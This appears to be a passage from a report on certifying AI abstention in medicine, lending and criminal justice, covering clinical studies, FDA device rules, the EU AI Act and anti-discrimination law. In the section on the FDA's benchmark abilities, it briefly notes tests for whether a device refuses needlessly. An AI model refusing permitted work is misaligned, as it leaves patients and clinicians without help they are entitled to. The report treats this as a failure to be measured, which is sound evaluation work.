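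The answer rate is just as easy to misread. ChestLink reported autonomously on 8.5% of all the Copenhagen films. The review lists 28% as sorted autonomously, but that is the share of *normal* films that ChestLink recognised. Using the wrong denominator can also make an error rate look too low. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023) describes another tool, in live use in Britain, that called 20% of films normal. Those calls were wrong for 0.77% of all films, which is the joint error. Dividing by the answer rate gives a selective error of about 3.9%, consistent with the study's negative predictive value of 96%. The auditing radiologists considered none of the 36 errors clinically significant.

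Error counts also don't measure how serious the errors are. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?* reports Plesner's later test of an AI tool at several thresholds. At the strictest threshold, the tool recognised 24.5% of unremarkable films and missed 0.1% of the others. Radiologists' reports had a sensitivity of only 87.2%. But when the researchers set the tool to a similar sensitivity, it made more critical misses than the radiologists did, and its mistakes were on average potentially more severe. Plesner's explanation is that the software, unlike radiologists, has no information about why the patient came in.

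Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. Only two of the 11 studies were prospective, and the larger was their own study of 575,549 screening films. The software called about 315,000 of these films normal, including 290 that it should have flagged as abnormal. The study also lists 260,058 films as truly abnormal and reports no false alarms. That would make 45% of a screening population abnormal, whereas the review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. The study may have counted every film that the software did not clear as abnormal. This would not affect the number of misses, but it would make the reported specificity of 100% meaningless.

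### How people respond when the advice stops

ChestLink and IDx-DR act without a doctor's agreement, but most medical and financial software gives advice that a person can ignore. People might trust a tool more if it sometimes abstains, because it seems more selective, or they might think it unreliable.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this on 455 people recruited online. Each made eight decisions about debts, pensions, credit cards and other personal finances. They chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their minds. For about half the participants, the AI withheld advice on two of the middle four decisions and displayed "No advice available." The others always got advice. On the last two decisions, everyone got the same kind of advice, and the researchers counted how often people switched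 to the recommended option.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention raised acceptance by 15.1 percentage points among the self-rated experts and lowered it by 5.3 points among the rest. The drop could be due to chance, but the difference between the groups was statistically significant. People's ratings of their own skill predicted who would respond well to abstention, but their actual accuracy on the questions did not.

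Abstention seems to have done more to keep the self-rated experts accepting the AI's corrections than to persuade more of them. On questions they had first got wrong, about 57% to 61% accepted the correction early on, whichever version of the AI they had. Later, acceptance fell to 41% among those who always got advice, but was 67% among those who had seen the AI abstain. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice is tiring to evaluate. The experts reported less mental effort with the abstaining version, but this accounted for an estimated 2.3 percentage points of the difference, so most of it remains unexplained.

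The result is harder to interpret because, where the first group got silence, the second got a recommendation to choose a particular good option, even if they had already picked another that was equally good. The experiment therefore compares silence with advice that was often useless, and some experts may have started ignoring it for that reason. The researchers looked for signs that such disagreement discouraged people and found none.

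The larger limitation of this experiment as evidence about certified tools is that its AI was never wrong and abstained at random, so accepting more of its answers could not do harm. With a real tool, people who accept more answers also accept more errors, and a certificate might encourage them to accept more. The participants also were not professionals responsible for patients or clients.

The information given with a deferral also affects how accurately people judge the case. In 2022, Bondi and colleagues showed people wildlife-camera photographs that a selective classifier had deferred, and varied what information came with them. People judged the photographs more accurately when they knew that the classifier had deferred but did not see its guess. Seeing a guess can influence reviewers even when the classifier has rejected it as unreliable.

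Prediction sets are a middle course between answering and abstaining. In a preregistered randomised trial by Cresswell and colleagues in 2024, people were more accurate with conformal sets, whose size varies with the difficulty of the case, than with fixed-size sets of the same coverage. Zhang and colleagues found in another experiment that year that prediction sets helped most on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small. On easy images, the sets helped no more than showing the model's top guesses, and sometimes less. None of these trials involved doctors making decisions about patients.

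### A guarantee on the machine's answers is not one on the outcome

Suppose the hospital accepts the scan tool's labels without a second reading, and radiologists read only the deferred scans. The tool gets 24 of its 800 answers wrong, as before. Suppose also that radiologists reading all 1,000 scans would make 40 errors, 20 of them on the 200 scans the tool defers.

| | Errors on the 800 answered scans | Errors on the 200 deferred scans | All errors |
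|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists read everything | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Tool answers, radiologists read the rest | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| The same, but deferred scans wear the radiologists out | 24 | 30 | 54 |

A certificate that limits selective error to 5% is valid in both of the last two rows, but in both, patients are worse off than with no tool. With other numbers they would be better off. We can't determine from the certificate whether the tool helps or harms patients, because it doesn't include how well people perform on either group of scans.

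In the mammography study, radiologists also struggled with cases in the middle zone, where the software would defer. A hospital therefore cannot assume that its doctors' usual error rate will apply to deferred cases, and the savings estimated by Singh and colleagues depend heavily on that rate.

Kim and colleagues also report that radiologists were least accurate where the software was most confident that there was no cancer, mainly because they raised false alarms. They suggest that the software could spare women needless recalls. It might, but the comparison favours the software. At the strictest setting, the researchers drew the boundary of this zone so that it contained no cancers. The software was therefore right on every case in the zone by construction, and the radiologists could err only by raising false alarms.

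A hospital could certify the joint outcome by recording the final decision on each case, whoever made it, finding out the right answer, and applying the binomial bound to those decisions. For 44 errors in 1,000 decisions, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be about 5.6%. But this guarantee would cover the staff as much as the software. New radiologists, longer shifts or a change in how the screen displays a deferral could each invalidate it, and the vendor controls none of these.

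### Who does the deferred work

Software that clears easy cases saves a smaller share of working time than the share of cases it answers. In Oulu, ChestLink would have removed 17.8% of the films from the radiologists' list, all of which it classified as plainly normal. If an abnormal film takes twice as long to read as a normal one, removing those films would save about 12% of the reading time.

When IDx-DR gives no result, even on a retest, the extra work falls to the eye clinic rather than the primary care clinic that took the photographs. At the trial's rates, 852 patients would produce 238 referrals for suspected disease, and the 33 patients without a result would add another 14% if their retests also failed.

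The deferral rate also depends on how many scans are urgent. The scan tool defers 20% of scans when one in ten is urgent and 33% when half are, so a department would get about two thirds more deferrals just when it had more urgent patients to treat. If the fallback had only enough staff for ordinary weeks, scans would build up in the queue while the certificate remained valid.

Sometimes the fallback itself does harm. Babies with a suspected hip deformity can have an ultrasound scan or an X-ray, but only the X-ray exposes them to radiation. *Radiation-Preserving Selective Imaging for Pediatric Hip Dysplasia* (Stothers, Stothers and colleagues, 2026) used conformal prediction to decide which children needed an X-ray as well as an ultrasound. The ultrasound measurements of the main hip angle had an average error of nearly 10 degrees. At cautious settings, with set coverage of about 90%, the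 system sent almost every child for an X-ray.

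## Legal texts: medical device rules and the EU AI Act

Neither American device law nor the European Union's AI Act contains a general duty to abstain. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could require a particular type of device to abstain, with a stated error limit, and it has set numerical limits of this kind for other medical tests. Under the AI Act, European certifiers can reject a system whose risks they find unacceptable, but the Act does not give them an error rate to apply.

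### How the FDA can set an error limit

American law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A company needs the FDA's approval to sell a Class III device, and the agency can attach conditions, such as further studies once the device is on sale. For Class II devices, the agency can impose special controls on every device of a given type. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lists performance standards and postmarket surveillance among these controls.

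The FDA writes the special controls for a new type of moderate-risk device when it authorises the first one. It did this in 2018 for IDx-DR, the eye test that sometimes returns no result. The regulation for that type of software, 21 CFR 886.1100, requires makers to measure sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with a confidence interval for each. The predictive values give the error rate for each kind of answer, so these makers already have to report much of what a certificate contains. But the regulation sets no pass mark or minimum answer rate.

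The FDA has set pass marks for other devices. Under 21 CFR 866.3328, a rapid influenza test compared with a molecular test must detect at least 80% of positive samples, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 70%. Makers must also retest their products every year against current strains. The rule therefore includes a limit, a confidence level and a response to distribution shift, and a special control for the scan tool could do the same. It might require, at 95% confidence, that no more than 1% of "normal" labels are wrong and that the tool answers at least 70% of scans.

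Later devices of the same type usually reach the market by a shorter route, the 510(k) notification, and most AI devices have used it. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* lists performance testing as part of that comparison. Without a numerical special control, the comparison does little to lower an error rate that the earlier device already had.

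The agency can also regulate software only if it counts as a device. Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the scan tool is a device, but a program that suggests drugs from a written record might not be. The FDA also does not decide how a hospital staffs its fallback. It can require a label that tells clinics what to do when the software gives no result, as it did for IDx-DR, but it relies on the clinics to follow it.

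### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA opened a consultation on generative AI, meaning software that produces text or other open-ended output. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no policy. The FDA states that the paper is not draft guidance, and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

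The FDA's discussion paper places each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One axis measures independence, from information that leaves the decision to the user, through advice that directs an action and action under a clinician's supervision, to fully autonomous action. The other measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) repeats some of the FDA's examples. Information about putting hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low for potential harm, while information about whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

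Neither axis measures how often the device is wrong. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Lenz reads independence as a substitute for probability, because less oversight makes harm from a wrong output more likely. If so, a chatbot that abstained on every doubtful question would fall in the same square as one that always guessed, as long as nobody checked either chatbot's answers.

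The grid also has no fixed legal consequences. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not map the grid onto the three device classes or specify how much evidence it would expect for each region.

### Deferral is one of the tested abilities

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. The developer runs the finished device through large sets of test cases (benchmarking) and checks it under real or realistic conditions of use (clinical confirmation).

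Benchmarking would cover up to ten abilities, depending on the device's use and risk. These explicitly include stopping or handing over when appropriate, which appears in several entries that Innolitics lists from the paper's appendix.

| Ability | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical recognition and escalation | How soon the device escalates a worsening case, and whether it escalates too little or too much |
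| Staying within scope | Whether users can push the device beyond its intended use, and whether it refuses needlessly |
| Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Gathering information | Whether it asks follow-up questions or settles on a diagnosis too early |
| Agentic conduct | Whether it stops for a human check before an irreversible action |

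Digital Health Insights likewise describes an exam in which a tool must recognise safety problems and escalate them to people. Counting needless refusals as failures has the same purpose as a certificate's minimum answer rate.

A device could do well on all of these tests and still have an unknown selective error in a particular hospital, because the benchmark cases are not a random sample of that hospital's patients. The paper also does not propose a maximum share of wrong answers. A score for "deferral" could have the same flaw as the guessing rate in AA-Omniscience, which can be low for a model whose few answers are often wrong. The FDA does want to test the device in the form people will use, not just the underlying model. That is the right thing to certify, given how much GPT 5.2's willingness to defer benefits claims changed with its instructions.

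Clinical confirmation comes closer to what a certificate needs. The FDA lists five approaches:

- running the device on past patients' data
- "shadow deployment", in which it runs in a live clinic but staff do not see its outputs
- conversations with actors playing patients
- review of real cases by clinicians
- prospective studies, sometimes randomised

Shadow deployment seems the most useful of these for certifying abstention. The cases come from the clinic's own patients, and a wrong answer harms nobody. If experts judge a random sample of the answers, the exact binomial bound applies. Shadow deployment also shows how many cases the staff would have to take over, but not how well they would handle those cases with the device's output in front of them.

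The FDA has not settled how large these studies should be or what to compare the device with. The law firm WSGR says the comparison could be a reference standard, a panel of clinicians or a typical clinician's performance, and that for some devices the human and the AI may be assessed together. Assessing them together would address the problem that a certificate on the machine's answers can be valid while patients are worse off.

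Another open question is who judges free-text answers. Innolitics reports that the paper allows for a language model as judge if it is independent of both the device maker and the model developer. Innolitics has proposed such judges since 2024, with people auditing them against an agreement rate above 95%. That check is coarse for a certificate with a 1% error limit, because the limit also has to allow for the judge's own mistakes.

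### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

In what may be the paper's most consequential idea, the FDA asks whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely once it is on the market.

Innolitics has campaigned for this. It argues that a premarket study captures one version of a model on one population, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The firm's clients would save money under the trade, but the argument has some force, because a certificate issued in January may no longer hold in June. Lenz doubts that the agency would follow through. Earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after sale to settle remaining questions about effectiveness, but she has found the device centre reluctant to use it. She also thinks the monitoring proposals, unlike the premarket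 ones, may require new powers.

The paper describes three kinds of monitoring. Repeating the benchmark can reveal that an update has made the model worse, but it can miss a change of patients because the test cases stay the same. Monitoring the inputs for drift can catch a change of patients but not a concept shift. Only review of real output samples by independent clinicians can catch all three problems, and it is the most expensive method.

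The size of those samples largely determines how good the trade is for patients. Suppose the FDA wants selective error below 1% but allows a device onto the market after 59 answers without a mistake, which is only enough to establish a limit of 5%. A device that is wrong 4% of the time has a 9% chance of passing. If it passes and answers 10,000 patients a month, about 400 of them get a wrong answer.

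Clinicians review 50 answers a month and raise an alarm if they find three or more errors. At a true error rate of 1%, this happens by chance in about 1.4% of months. The device with a 4% error rate sets off the alarm in only about a third of months, so catching it takes three months on average, by which time it has given more than 1,200 wrong answers. If the clinicians reviewed 300 answers a month and set the alarm at eight errors, they would catch it in the first month about nine times in ten. A regulator that accepted weaker evidence without fixing the size of the review would therefore give up a good deal of assurance and get very little protection in return.

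Changes to the underlying model make the trade harder. Many devices will run on a model that another company owns and updates. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes several possible responses to such changes, from a note in the manufacturer's records to FDA authorisation before the change. One is a predetermined change control plan, under which the FDA approves in advance the changes a manufacturer may make. For an abstaining device, such a plan could allow a model update provided the manufacturer recertifies the threshold on new cases.

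### What the comments asked for

The comment period ended on October 19, 2026. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

The comment most relevant to abstention is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which supports the two axes but objects to testing for general "competency". The Chamber wants tests of specific tasks, including "recognizing when escalation is warranted", that identify where a system performs reliably and where it does not. A developer could use the results to set a threshold for answering. However, the Chamber does not ask for an error limit, and it wants the FDA to develop the standards with industry.

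It also warns against sharp boundaries on the grid, because companies would design around the boundary instead of the risk. If only devices above a certain risk level needed a certificate, a vendor might likewise describe its product's purpose to keep it just below that level.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This is reasonable for the answers a device gives, but it works less well for the cases it defers, where the result depends on the hospital's staff.

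Formal policy could take years. Covington compares the paper with a 2019 one on AI devices in general, which the FDA followed with an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later. But the agency approved the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had authorised them or any guidance existed. It could likewise introduce a requirement to abstain through a decision on one device.

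There may be few such decisions to build on so far. The Congressional Research Service found no generative device that the FDA appeared to have authorised. Innolitics names one, UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025, but describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed medical protocol. The two sources may define "generative device" differently.

### What the AI Act requires

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to "high-risk" systems. Five of the Act's articles are relevant to certified abstention, but none mentions it.

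| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable" | How many errors are acceptable |
| 13, transparency | Instructions must state the accuracy users can expect and what may affect it | Whether that means accuracy on all cases or only on answered ones |
| 14, human oversight | A person must be able to disregard, override or stop the system | Whether the system has to hand over a case itself |
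| 15, accuracy and robustness | An "appropriate level of accuracy", with the metrics declared | The level and the metrics |
| 43, conformity assessment | An assessment before sale, and another after a substantial modification | Any statistical test |

Article 9 of the AI Act is the most promising basis for a certificate. It requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. A provider could comply by fixing a limit on selective error in advance and certifying it with *Learn then Test*, but could also comply by setting a target for average accuracy, without any abstention.

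Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a system to be designed so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for the tendency to rely on it too much, and decide not to use its output. It does not require the system to defer to that person, who therefore has to notice the doubtful cases. A system that abstains would make this oversight easier by pointing those cases out, and a provider could offer abstention as one way to comply.

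Article 15 adds that robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", including backup or fail-safe plans. A fallback for deferred cases could plausibly count as one, but the word "may" makes these solutions optional. Declaring accuracy is mandatory, but the maker can choose a flattering figure. The maker of the scan tool could declare 97%, the tool's accuracy on the scans it answers at a threshold of 0.80, or 92%, its accuracy when it has to label every scan. A hospital could not tell from either figure that, at the 0.80 threshold, the tool leaves a fifth of the scans to the radiologists. Article 13 also requires instructions to describe the system's limitations, and a strict assessor could insist that they include the answer rate.

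### Medical devices under the Act

A medical device that is an AI system, or uses one as a safety component, is high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act if European device law requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess it. That law requires this assessment for devices in Class IIa or above, which includes most diagnostic software. ChestLink, for example, is in Class IIb. Under Article 43, the notified body also checks the AI Act's requirements during the device assessment, so no second procedure is needed.

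Under the AI Act, a notified body could refuse to certify a tool unless it abstains on doubtful cases, on the grounds that its residual risk would otherwise be unacceptable. But that decision would apply only to that device. Another notified body could accept a similar tool that doesn't abstain, and neither can make a rule for the whole market, as the FDA can with a special control. The EU's Medical Device Regulation doesn't set such a rule either. It requires software to perform reliably and repeatably in line with its intended use, but sets no general limit on errors.

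These parts of the AI Act do not yet bind device makers. The 2024 text applies them to medical devices from August 2, 2027, and to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to move the dates to August 2, 2028 for products such as medical devices and December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses. Devices already on sale when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly.

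The Act's requirements for high-risk systems may also stop applying directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving device law to a different section of the Act's first annex. It would then have to write the high-risk requirements into device law through further legislation.

### The missing standards

The Act leaves its numbers and methods to technical standards. A European standards body writes a harmonised standard at the Commission's request, and the EU then lists it in its Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system that meets such a standard counts as meeting the requirements the standard covers. If a harmonised standard defined "accuracy" for abstaining systems as selective error, with an answer rate and a confidence limit, most providers would probably follow it. If suitable standards do not arrive, the Commission can write its own common specifications.

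The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the AI Act's standards, which was a main reason for the proposed delay to the Act. Their first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management, not accuracy.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a separate, more directly relevant project on uncertainty quantification in AI systems, TS 25223. An international technical specification would not give a provider the presumption of conformity under Article 40 unless a European standards body adopted it and the EU listed it. Even then, a standard for measuring uncertainty would not set a limit on the error a hospital may accept. Some researchers have proposed adding numerical limits to the Act.

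### Uncertainty estimates for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers must document them and give information to the companies that build on them, but the Act sets no accuracy requirement for the models themselves. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova, 2024) argues that uncertainty estimation should be a required part of deploying a model and could help meet the Act's demands for transparency and accuracy.

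The case for requiring developers to supply a confidence score is strongest for companies that build on their models. A firm that builds a medical assistant on another company's model needs such a score to set a threshold for when the assistant should answer. Without one, the firm can still measure how well repeated answers agree, but it has to pay for each extra answer.

Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova also raise an objection to their own proposal: estimating uncertainty takes more computation. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and gives its developer extra duties, if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Making a model more cautious in this way could therefore push it above that threshold.

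How serious this is depends on the method. Suppose a model takes 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A deep ensemble of five such models takes 2 × 10²⁵, twice the Act's threshold, although the developer can argue to the Commission that it does not pose a systemic risk. Asking a finished model the same question 20 times adds nothing to its training, but each answer takes more computation. Once someone has labelled the calibration cases, setting a conformal threshold adds very little computation to training or answering. The Act's threshold therefore discourages ensembles but not the other two methods, though ensembles did most to improve the ranking of errors in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments.

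General-purpose models pose a harder problem because they have no single population of cases. The developer can publish a confidence score, but only the company or hospital using the model for a particular purpose can collect the sample needed for an error limit.

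## Legal texts: credit, reoffending risk and public benefits

When the scan tool abstains, the scan keeps its usual place in the queue, so the patient loses little. In lending, criminal justice and public benefits, the wait itself can do harm. A family whose mortgage application goes to an underwriter may lose the house to another buyer, and a prisoner stays in prison while the authorities put off a parole review. The harm from an abstention depends on what happens to the person while the case is open, and the law often limits how long it can stay open.

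| Case | While it waits | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| New consumer loan, US | No money | Decision within 30 days of a completed application |
| Parole review after the minimum term, UK | The prisoner stays in prison | A "speedy" decision, under human rights law |
| New unemployment claim, US | No payment | Federal standard of 87% of first payments within 14 or 21 days, depending on the state |
| Application for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, US | No cover | 45 days, or 90 if the claim rests on disability |
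| Proposed end to a welfare payment, US | Payments continue | A hearing before payments stop |

When a tool abstains on whether to stop a benefit, the recipient is protected because payments continue, but a claimant whose new application it abstains on gets nothing in the meantime. This difference remains even if the tool's error rate is the same for both kinds of case.

### Withholding a prediction or showing it with a warning

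*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of handling an uncertain prediction under UK law. In both, a person always makes the final decision. Selective abstention withholds the prediction from that person. Selective friction shows the prediction with its confidence, as a warning meant to slow the person down. When the model is confident, both systems show the prediction alone.

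Their first case study is consumer credit, where a model predicts whether an applicant will repay. Lenders hold less or worse data on some minority groups, so the model tends to be less certain about applicants from those groups. Under selective abstention, these applicants go to manual review more often, so they wait longer and their result depends more on which loan officer they get.

A 2026 revision replaced the original second case study, on content moderation, with one on the risk of reoffending. West Yorkshire Police, for example, use software that grades this risk as low, medium or high, and their policy treats the grade as support for a decision. In the simplified version that Sargeant and colleagues analyse, a judge gives a light sentence to people predicted to be low-risk and a strict one to the rest. Predictions for women and ethnic minorities would probably be more uncertain because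 the training data under-represent them. The constitutional starting point is a judge deciding unaided, so anyone who wants to add a tool has to show that it improves on the judge's unaided decisions.

Friction can also hurt applicants. When the model predicts with low confidence that an applicant will repay, a loan officer who distrusts the warning or the applicant may refuse a loan that the model alone would have granted. An officer who knows something the model doesn't could instead help an applicant by granting a loan despite an uncertain prediction of default, but Sargeant and colleagues doubt that this happens often. They cite a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang as showing that most overrides by lenders are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged. That study examined American bail judges, not lenders, so it is good evidence for the reoffending case but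 much weaker evidence about loan officers.

### When a neutral threshold discriminates

The UK's Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex, and allows almost no defence for it. Sargeant and colleagues think neither system is likely to break this rule, because a model's uncertainty has many causes and is not a close enough stand-in for race or sex.

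Indirect discrimination is the greater legal risk. A court would ask whether a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The abstention threshold is a neutral rule, and the disadvantage could be slower, less consistent review. The lender's aim would be to avoid wrong refusals, but it would have to explain why it did not choose a less discriminatory method, such as recalibrating the model, setting separate thresholds for different groups, or using friction.

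The 2025 version concluded that "selective abstention is not a lawful solution". The revision is more careful and more convincing. It says that a lender would carry a heavy burden to show that abstention is necessary, and that whether friction is lawful depends on evidence from each deployment.

Even the revised argument probably overstates friction's advantage. Both systems single out the same people, so if 10% of one group and 25% of another fall below the threshold, those are the deferral rates under abstention and the warning rates under friction. Friction is less discriminatory only if a warning does less harm than a manual review. Data protection law treats access to a human reviewer as a safeguard, and a review that takes a day and corrects the model's mistakes might not be a disadvantage.

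Separate thresholds may also be unlawful. According to the 2025 version, handling groups explicitly could amount to direct discrimination, yet the revision lists group thresholds among the less discriminatory alternatives. For a certificate, a lender can measure selective error for men and women separately without treating anyone differently, but requiring more confidence before answering women's applications than men's is legally riskier.

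### People may follow a prediction they can see

Friction can replace abstention only if it prevents errors about as well. People tend to rely too much on a machine's output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias, and a warning may not stop them.

Suppose loan officers deciding alone get 700 of 1,000 uncertain applications right, and the model would get 600 right. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 460 applications. The officers are right on 280 of these and the model on 180. If the officers see the predictions and defer to the model in half of the disagreements, regardless of who is right, they lose 140 correct decisions and gain 90, so their total falls to 650. If the model would get 800 right instead, deferring equally often raises the total to 750.

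Showing the prediction therefore helps if the model beats the officers on uncertain cases, or if they can tell when to believe it. A limit on selective error does not establish whether either condition holds. To defend either system in court, a lender would need a trial comparing the two on its own applications. In the wildlife-photograph experiment described earlier, people judged deferred cases more accurately when they did not see the classifier's guess, which supports abstention.

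The Wisconsin Supreme Court tried something close to friction in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as the score was not the sole basis for the sentence. It also required written warnings, including one that some studies had raised questions about how the tool classifies minority offenders. Sargeant and colleagues accept the criticism that such warnings do little, because judges have limited ability to evaluate the tool and the score anchors their thinking.

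The EU's AI Act also relies on awareness, through the duty in Article 14 to help overseers stay alert to automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this duty falls on the provider, although some causes of the bias lie in users' motivation and in how their employer organises the work. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because often nobody can establish what an unbiased decision would have been. Withholding the prediction avoids these problems on deferred cases, but it does nothing about over-reliance in cases where the tool does give a prediction.

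### Data protection and public bodies

That over-reliance matters in data protection law. The UK version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) used to forbid solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless the person consented, a contract made them necessary or legislation authorised them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this rule, keeping the tight restrictions mainly for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention.

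When the tool defers a case, a person decides it. When the tool answers, staff may approve the answer without looking because they know it abstains when in doubt, and a certificate would give them another reason to do so. Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording the confidence score, why the tool did or did not abstain, and whether the person agreed with it. A lender whose staff agreed with 99.9% of the answers after two seconds each would struggle to call their involvement meaningful.

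Public authorities in Britain must also have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check properly whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. By the same reasoning, a police force that bought an abstaining tool should probably compare both error rates and abstention rates across groups, so a certificate that gave only overall selective error would not be enough.

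*Unequal Uncertainty* barely covers administrative law, but two established principles apply to abstention. Officials may not follow a policy so rigidly that they refuse to consider exceptions, and they may not hand over a decision that Parliament entrusted to them. A regulator that required officials to accept every certified answer would risk breaching both. A rule that only stopped the tool from answering doubtful cases would be much safer, because it would leave more of the decision with the official.

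### Deadlines and reasons in American lending

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally give a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell a consumer the result. After an adverse action, the lender must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them.

Regulation B's definition of adverse action includes refusing credit in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested. Deferring an application to an underwriter is not a refusal, so it does not trigger the adverse action notice, but it does not pause the 30-day notification deadline either.

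What the lender can do next depends on why the tool abstained. If the file lacks a pay slip, the lender can send a notice of incompleteness that names the missing document and sets a reasonable deadline for it. If the file is complete but the model's prediction is too uncertain, the lender still has to decide, so it needs enough underwriters. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications a month and defers 20% of them, but its underwriters can handle only 1,500. The backlog grows by 500 a month. After three months it equals a month's work, and the bank will start to miss the decision deadline for newly deferred applications, even if every answer the tool gives is correct.

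Lenders deferred cases long before modern AI, and the official commentary on Regulation B covers the practice. An application whose credit score leads to neither approval nor denial falls into a "gray band" and may go to a person for assessment. If that person refuses the loan, the stated reasons must come from both the scoring system and the human assessment. "The model was not confident" would hardly be specific enough, since under Regulation B a lender already can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. An abstaining tool would need to identify the facts in the file that kept it from approving the loan. "Limited credit experience", one of the sample reasons in Regulation B, might often fit.

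### Disparate impact in late 2026

American law calls indirect discrimination disparate impact, and its scope has narrowed this year. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removed every reference to disparate impact from Regulation B, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The rule took effect on July 21. The CFPB holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits only intentional discrimination.

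Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Fair housing groups and two analytics firms filed the first in Washington in May. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed the second suit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

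Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims under that Act. The plaintiffs in the first suit draw this contrast, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026). In January the federal housing department (HUD, 2026) proposed removing its own disparate impact regulations, but removing them would not overturn the Court's reading of the Act.

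If a lender's threshold deferred Black applicants twice as often as white applicants, and they lost loans because of the delay, the evidence needed for a legal claim would depend on the type of loan. A claim over a car loan under the current Regulation B would need evidence that the lender intended to discriminate. The effect alone could still support a claim over a mortgage, though the lender could try to justify the threshold.

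State law may fill some of the gap. In September, 14 state attorneys general promised to keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has its own disparate impact rule, but lenders object that it pushes them towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A duty to equalise abstention rates would face the same objection if lenders could comply only by setting a separate threshold for each race.

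Lenders may be unable to certify error rates by race, because Regulation B generally forbids them from asking an applicant's race, with exceptions such as mortgages. For a credit card, they would have to infer race from names and addresses. Errors in those guesses would add uncertainty that the binomial bound leaves out.

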